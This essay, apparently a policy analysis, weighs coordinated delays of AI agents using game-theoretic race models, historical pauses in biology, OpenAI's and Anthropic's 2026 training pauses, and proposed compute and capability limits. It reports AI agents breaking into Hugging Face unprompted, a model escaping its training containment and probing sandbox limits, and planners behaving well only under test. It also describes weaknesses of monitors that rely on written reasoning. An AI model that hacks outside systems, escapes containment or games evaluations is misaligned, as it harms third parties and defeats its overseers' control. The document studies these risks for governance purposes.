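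The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to race at that speed. Because the model assumes a race, it can't be used as evidence that there is one. It is more useful for comparing policies. For example, Gan notes that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to audits and safety controls but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord leaves each lab with as much reason to race as before.

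### A leader who waits alone

The payoff to a leader that slows down alone depends on what its rival does next. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader keeps pace with safety research until the rival catches up. If the rival then does the same, both stay safe. If the rival races throughout and the leader has to resume racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough for a profit-maximising firm to reject the slowdown. In Gan's model, when one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partway, so risk falls much less than if the rule bound everyone.

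The length of the lead limits how long a leader can wait before someone overtakes it. If a follower is L months behind and works at a fraction f of the normal pace, while the leader works at a smaller fraction l, the follower draws level after L / (f − l) months. For a lead of six months this gives:

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Time until the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 6 months |
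| Half | Normal | 12 months |
| Stopped | Half | 12 months |
| A quarter | Half | 24 months |

A follower might slow down when the leader does, because it learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that stays six months behind. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, it needs half the leader's computing power to keep up. If the leader's findings spread, the follower's own research need only equal what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would achieve. Such a follower would lose the source of most of its progress once the leader stopped.

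The six-month lead in that model is an assumption, and real leads are hard to establish. The three flagship launches of November 2026 came within ten days of each other, which suggests that the top companies are months apart at most. But release dates don't measure ability, and a company may have a much better unreleased system. With a lead of about three months, a leader could stop completely for about three months, or for six if its followers slowed to half their pace. A wait of several years would require a far larger lead than these launches suggest.

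A leader that postponed only its agents would be in a better position than one that stopped all research. It could keep improving its predictive models and turn them into agents fairly quickly if a rival came close. But if it sold access to those models, rivals might build agents on them and catch up sooner. A leader may also lose less by being second than it fears. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first.

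A leader that waits alone therefore does delay the frontier, but only by roughly the length of its lead if followers keep up their pace. A company in second place can't delay the frontier directly, but it can relieve pressure on the leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose that three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, that they know each other's capabilities, and that enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the second team drops out, the leader's gap over its nearest rival grows from 0.2 to 0.8, and it raises its safety level to 0.8. The same team still wins, but the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

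### Fatalism and the least cautious builder

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as irresistible and any delay that can't last forever as worthless. She argues that economic forces are often weaker than they assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. This example shows that valuable technologies can be slow to arrive, but few people in that field recognized the potential value, whereas AI developers clearly do.

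Grace also disputes that coordination requires something like a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would be bad for them. Similarly, if building a certain kind of agent were likely to kill its builders, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence. She also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree.

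Racing may be a mistake even when the other side races. In one of Grace's examples, a player that puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of being first, but half of the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival. If unaligned AI carries a 7 per cent chance of doom and there is a small chance that the rival would misuse a victory, the player does best to work only on safety, because making the likely winner much safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace calls the models flawed, but they undermine the assumption that a player must race if its rival does.

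The main counterargument is that the least cautious builder determines the risk. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expects five more actors to have the dangerous capability within two years of the first. If each of the six complied independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.74, and it would keep falling as more actors gained the capability. Yudkowsky concludes that even joint restraint by the powerful actors only postpones the deadline, unless hardware and software progress also stops. Grace replies that his scenario assumes a world full of groups that are either trying to destroy it or badly mistaken about the danger, which she doesn't take for granted.

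The strength of the counter-reply depends on whether only the first company to succeed affects the outcome. Suppose a careful company's agents would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's 20 per cent. If only the first success matters, and the careful company would have been first, its decision to wait raises the risk from 5 to 20 per cent. Waiting then helps only if the extra months cut the careless company's risk by more than three quarters. But if each company would build agents regardless of what the other does, and the risks are independent, the careful company's decision to wait lowers the total risk from 24 to 20 per cent.

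The second case is closer to the present market, where several companies sell agents at once. Restraint by the careful company helps only a little in this case. Getting the careless company to wait would reduce the risk from 24 to 5 per cent, but that company is less likely to volunteer.

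## Cases in which researchers and developers held back

The games and race models above use invented payoffs. Actual cases of scientists and AI companies holding back provide evidence of how long they stopped, why they started again and whether their rivals joined them. The record is biased because it omits pauses that companies kept secret and pauses that managers considered but rejected.

### Two pauses in biology

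In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into them. They proposed waiting until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

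The moratorium lasted seven months, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories in other countries complied with it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules, which were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists knew little more about the hazards than they had in July, but they ended the moratorium because they had agreed on how to contain them.

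Like the delay strategy, the biologists' moratorium stopped one risky kind of work while the rest of the field carried on, and it began before anyone had come to harm. But the biologists had an easier task than AI developers would. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and several of the people who had developed it signed the letter. Profit hardly mattered yet. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, the company that built a business on it, started only in 1976. A secret experiment in a university laboratory would have been hard to detect, but academics gain little from results they can't publish, and publishing would have revealed the experiment. An AI company can earn money from an agent without telling anyone how the company trained it.

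The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer. This research makes a virus more dangerous or easier to catch in order to study it. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, later said the pause had halted 21 projects, 10 of which then received exceptions. The pause ended after 38 months, on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Officials resumed funding because they had a better way to approve projects, although scientists still disagreed about the danger after a government-commissioned study of the risks and benefits.

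This pause also covered only the most dangerous part of a field, and officials used the time to study the risks. A single funder could impose it on a couple of dozen projects with little commercial value. The relevant experiments were easy to detect because researchers had described them in their grant applications. Laboratories that relied on other governments could continue. No single funder has that much control over frontier AI developers. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

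### Requests and promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that collected more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control such systems. They wanted developers to spend the pause writing safety protocols for outside experts to audit, but did not make understanding the systems a condition for resuming. No major developer stopped, and Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, that year.

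Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what developers would have done with the extra time, since the 2023 models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a delay before anyone built agents would have left researchers with little to study, which is a problem for the strategy in its original form.

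In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leading company would take this position if it expected to gain nothing by waiting alone once its lead ran out. In June, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog, which is critical of the company, said Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

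In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that capabilities might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, while every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

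Signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing and, like other public statements, isn't evidence of which of the two games developers are in. The statement is better evidence that senior staff at rival companies think coordination is what is missing. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within two months OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped part of their training without any agreement, though neither had stopped in the sense Gao probably meant.

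### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. By 18 September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged break-ins by their models during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

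OpenAI first restricted work on a single model, its next flagship, Astra. On 7 August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model for security reasons. That suggests Anthropic's old promise had not led to any well-known pause in the two and a half years it was in force.

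On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause. It had stopped deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned RL run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons, and describes work on securing research environments, alignment, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, less than a week after the large run restarted.

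The next pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped a training run after the research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the company also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

News reports disagree about when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is probably a typo for 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same date, citing OpenAI's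 incident report. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) wrote on 26 September that the escape had happened the previous weekend, which fits because 20 September was a Sunday.

OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, frontier models now train offline. They practise browsing and using applications on a stored copy of the web, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. OpenAI resumed training agents but limited what they could do during training.

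On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

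OpenAI's rivals did not join its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This is closer to postponing an agent because of its behaviour, but OpenAI still launched another flagship model by mid-November.

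### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused some of its training in the same summer. It stopped using its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause affected unreleased models and followed incidents the company had disclosed in late July.

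Both companies had discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and each had reason to fear liability and embarrassment if it happened again, so it would be a stretch to say that Anthropic followed OpenAI. In Grace's game, an incident like this raises every developer's estimate of d, the chance of catastrophe, at the same time. Companies may then slow down together without trusting each other. But they are likely to resume once they think they have fixed the problem, and rivals that have had no such incident have less reason to stop.

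*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's 30 November announcement, in which Amodei writes that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead were three months and its rivals kept up their pace, six weeks would use up about half of that lead.

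Anthropic may be giving up less than it seems, since it has paused only pretraining. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

Techtrenches.dev similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining start, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The blog also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

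Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though they evidently did not see it as a disaster. The company also kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on 9 November.

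Anthropic had given up more when it held back an earlier version of Mythos from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. This delay of about four months is the longest case of restraint by an AI developer described here. But Anthropic postponed only the general release, and a company can still use an unreleased model internally.

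For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

### What rivals copied

The table sets out the main cases. In the AI cases, companies were readier to copy each other's statements and procedures than their pauses.

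| Case | Who stopped | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Containment rules | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US government, as funder | New funding for work on three groups of viruses | 38 months | A review procedure for proposals | Other funders were free to continue |
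| Open letter, 2023 | Nobody | Nothing (the request covered training beyond GPT-4) | 6 months requested | Not applicable | No |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023–26 | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing | Not applicable | Anthropic withdrew the pledge | Not applicable |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing (the request was for tools) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Staff of several rivals signed |
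| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Deployment-focused RL and its largest planned RL run | 2 weeks for the former, until 28 August for the latter | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic also paused, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | OpenAI also paused, after its own incident |
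| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs and offline training | No |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January, after work on security and alignment | Too early to tell |

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state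 newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Companies seem to have only partly kept even their promise about evaluators. Zvi writes that they let evaluators in but withhold some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. This makes it harder for one company to reassure another that it has stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable, and presumes that he would still object.

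In both games, each developer prefers waiting together to building together. If Zvi is right, Anthropic does not have that preference about a full pause, so neither game describes its view. In that case, a treaty that solved the problem of trust would not be enough to persuade the company to pause. The assurance game fits Anthropic's view of a slower pace better, since Amodei wants all frontier companies to slow down and proposes legislation to require it.

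### Stopping agents or stopping predictors

OpenAI's pauses came closest to the delay strategy in what they stopped, since they suspended RL and tool use, which turn a predictive model into an agent. The wording of the September pause is ambiguous, because "with tool-use" might apply only to inference or to training and evaluation as well. If it applies to all three, ordinary pretraining could have continued. OpenAI mentioned only RL training and internal inference when it resumed, which fits this reading. The pause postponed the training of new agents but seems to have left customers free to use those already on sale.

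Anthropic's November delay postpones pretraining, the predictive stage that the delay strategy would allow, but the company can still use RL to turn its existing models into better agents. The delay also postpones later agents, because each new generation starts from a new pretrained model. Suppose that pretraining takes three months and RL another two. If Anthropic starts in early January instead of mid-November, the new agent is ready in early June instead of mid-April.

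Security is a sensible reason to wait at the predictive stage. Someone who steals a pretrained model can turn it into an agent by adding RL and a scaffold, so a laboratory that builds only predictors still has to guard them as if they were agents. A rule that allowed ever more capable pretrained models would make this problem worse during the delay. Anthropic's choice is therefore some evidence against treating pretraining as harmless, although the company did not present it as a judgement about predictors and agents.

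Because the two companies stopped at different stages, a joint delay would have to cover both stages, or each developer would have to agree to give up the work it most wants to continue. Neither company has yet volunteered to stop improving agents for as long as six weeks.

### What the pauses waited for

None of the AI pauses is known to have required anyone to understand a model's internals before work resumed. In September OpenAI tested whether agents could leave their environment and whether its monitors would notice. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This tested containment and did not involve finding out why a model tried to leave, so a model could pass while pursuing a goal that nobody had identified.

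OpenAI may not know which route the model took in September. The-geek.ru reports that the company could not determine it, although The Tribune mentions a configuration error. OpenAI resumed after finding and closing several possible routes. The monitoring it expanded in August cannot replace an understanding of the model's internals, because it relies on the reasoning that the model writes out as text, which may not fully reflect the computation behind the answer.

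If a company pauses until its containment is secure, it can usually estimate how many weeks the pause will last, because engineers can list the weaknesses, repair them and try to break in again. A company that promises its investors and customers that it will resume in January needs a condition of this kind. Nobody can yet say when a frontier model will be understood, so a company that paused until then would be accepting a pause of unknown length. The biologists of 1974 had said that either better knowledge or better containment would be enough, and containment came first. If a delay on agents offered the same choice, developers would probably resume as soon as they had a secure enough sandbox.

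Anthropic's November delay comes somewhat closer to the delay strategy, because alignment concerns the model itself and not only the safeguards around it. Amodei writes in the same essay that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can see what is happening inside it. But he does not make starting in January conditional on a particular level of insight. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise lets Anthropic continue by default, whereas the delay strategy would have developers wait until they had evidence of safety from inside the model. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time if his belief were wrong.

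## Writing and checking a rule that stops agents but not predictors

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided what their own 2026 pauses covered and when they ended. An agreement between rivals needs a rule that both companies' lawyers would interpret the same way, and outsiders need a way to detect a breach. OpenAI could tell its own staff to stop "tool-use (defined broadly)", but a competitor could hardly rely on such vague wording.

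### Five places to put the limit

| Limit on | Catches | Misses | What an inspector could observe | Leaves predictors free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on long tasks | Training that rewards plans with many steps | Agents trained by imitation, or made with a scaffold alone | Training code, practice tasks and logs, from inside the company | Yes |
| Total training compute | Any very large training run | Small runs that build on a finished model | Chips, electricity and purchases | No |
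| Affordances at deployment | Products that act without approval | Internal use and private copies | Public products directly, internal use only through logs | Yes |
| Length of unsupervised operation | Long autonomous projects | Many short runs in parallel | Logs of actions and approvals | Yes |
| Measured capability | Dangerous abilities, however the model got them | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Test results, given access to the model | Only if the tests require acting |

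A limit on RL might forbid training on any task in which the model takes more than 20 actions before it gets a score. Such training rewards a model for making plans that succeed, which is close to what the delay is meant to prevent. But a developer could split a 200-action task into ten 20-action tasks and score each one. The developer could also skip RL and train the model to imitate records of another agent's successful runs. This is ordinary prediction training, so an inspector would have to read the data to notice anything unusual.

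Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip widely used since 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so the run would take about 1,700 of them 100 days. Frontier runs have used many times more. Hardware on that scale is hard to hide, but it looks much the same whether the model is learning to predict protein shapes or to trade shares.

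An inspector can check a limit on what actions an AI product can take by buying the product and asking it to do something prohibited, such as sending an email. This test can't detect agents that a company runs only for itself. Required human approval may also become a formality if one employee has to handle hundreds of requests an hour.

Limits on unsupervised time have a similar weakness, because 1,000 agents with half an hour each can do 500 hours of work between check-ins. A better rule would count the total actions of all the copies working on a project. Persistence does seem to matter for safety. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

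A capability limit avoids disputes about how a developer built the system. However, the developer has to build the system before anyone can test it, and better scaffolding may make it more capable after it has passed the test.

Only limits on use could withdraw today's agents, because developers have already trained them.

### The cost of conversion

How well a limit on agents holds depends partly on how easily someone can turn a permitted predictor into an agent. Adding a scaffold requires no training, and fine-tuning has historically added little cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Most of the techniques improved test scores as much as a fivefold increase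 in training compute would have.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for a more ambitious conversion. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3. Turning the base version of V3 into R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 more, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. That is about 5 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3, and would cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. This estimate excludes failed experiments and salaries.

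Frontier companies have since devoted a larger share of their training compute to RL. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Training on long tasks takes especially large amounts of compute, because the model may work for hours before it receives a single score. R1 was also mainly a reasoning model for mathematics and programming, so its 5 per cent is probably too low for a good coding agent of 2026. Frontier companies rarely publish how much compute they use to turn a predictor into an agent.

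Others can copy the result with much less compute. The DeepSeek team trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, without any RL. One of them did better than a model of the same size that the team had trained directly with RL. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improved an existing model's reasoning with only 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. Once a capable agent exists, training on its recorded work can therefore replace much of the RL that a rule would forbid. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants stricter measures against this kind of copying, known as distillation.

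Suppose a rule requires approval for training runs above 10^25 operations, and a company has an approved predictor that took 10^26 to train. At DeepSeek's ratio, converting it into an agent takes 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold. Regulators could close this gap by counting the original compute towards any later training. A hospital that adapted the predictor to read scans would then need approval too, and inspectors would have to look for runs a twentieth the size of the original.

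The alternative is to guard the predictor's weights and let people use it only through a monitored service. This would work tolerably well for oracles, but microscope AI requires access to the weights, so researchers would have to study them in secure facilities, and fewer people could take part. A rule that lets predictors keep improving can probably prevent people from turning them into agents only if it also limits who may have a copy of the weights.

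### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and no regulator can recall the copies. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on one H100 GPU. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Inspectors who look for large data centres would miss a model running on either.

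Some of these models don't need to be converted into agents. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, the open model that Arghal and colleagues observed collecting keys in mazes, to use tools before releasing it in 2025. A delay that began now would leave such agents in circulation, and people could keep improving the scaffolds around them.

How much this weakens a delay depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the gap averaged about three months. It may have changed in the year since, but if it is still about three months, a freeze on closed agents alone would soon have little effect on what the public could use.

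A rule could still stop the gap from closing further by covering new releases. Anyone can turn a published predictor into an agent, so the rule would have to treat publishing a predictor's weights as releasing an agent. OpenAI took a more permissive view in *AI progress and recommendations*, arguing that open-source models about as capable as those of the time should face minimal additional regulation, which leaves room for limits on much stronger ones. Regulators could also require cloud companies to check who runs open models on thousands of chips, because an agent on one gaming card can do much less than 10,000 copies working together.

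### Proposals that single out agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments prevent developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It defines these as agents that prefer the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. Its main concern is agents trained with reinforcement learning that plan far ahead more effectively than people.

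Cohen and colleagues would not rely on testing to decide which of these agents are safe. A capable planner that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. If the test is realistic enough to fool the agent, it may also be realistic enough for the agent to do damage. They therefore want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents and to require developers to report on them. This avoids relying on tests, but somebody still has to estimate which resources are enough to build such an agent, and that estimate will go out of date as training methods improve.

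In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building systems that are all three of highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under safety requirements that get stricter as the properties increase in number and strength. For example, AlphaFold is intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but neither is general.

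Because those properties are hard to measure, Aguirre adds limits that are easier to check. He would cap training at 10^27 operations and running a model at 10^20 operations per second. About 290,000 H100s would reach the training cap in 100 days, and about 100,000 at their theoretical peak would reach the cap on running a model. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, including personal liability for executives. His proposal is the closest of these to the delay strategy, although the hard cap would eventually stop predictors too. A regulator applying it in late 2026 would have to decide almost at once whether the leading coding agents already combine all three properties.

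The most restrictive draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have stopped it. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the practical speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

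The draft separately limits post-training to 10^23 operations. Converting the largest permitted model into an agent would take 5 × 10^22 at DeepSeek's ratio, so the limit would allow it. Scher and colleagues evidently rely on keeping every new model fairly weak, whether or not it is an agent. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms let a small training run achieve what once took a large one. Their approach is easier to enforce than a rule against agents, but it also stops the improvement in predictors that was supposed to make waiting bearable.

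### Proposals that slow everything

Bengio designs non-agentic systems, but in a November interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he focused on training in general. He said the most urgent place to stop the advance is the compute that companies use to train their next generations. He also said that most computing power goes into training future machines and too little into using existing ones for society's benefit. A limit on training compute would also apply to a very large Scientist AI unless regulators made an exception, and to do that they would again have to distinguish agents from predictors.

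Amodei's proposal for US law applies only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
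- Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work.
- Regulators could block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

In June, Amodei proposed a compute threshold to decide which models needed testing, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026). By November he preferred capability thresholds to caps on compute. He gave no values for the capability thresholds and would let a qualified agency choose them.

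The waiting period is the only one of the five aimed at something agents do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, while six of the legal version's 60-to-90-day waits add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. The legal version would therefore add a meaningful delay, provided that companies didn't use the exemption for safety work to continue capability research.

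Zvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement for them that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps one framework for SB 53, a California law, and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would have no condition for lifting it and, judging by its name, would apply to superintelligent oracles as well as agents.

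### OpenAI's limit on prediction

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

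Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th fragment of a text with N fragments, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gives the next three fragments of a program probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average the model is as uncertain as someone guessing between slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower is better.

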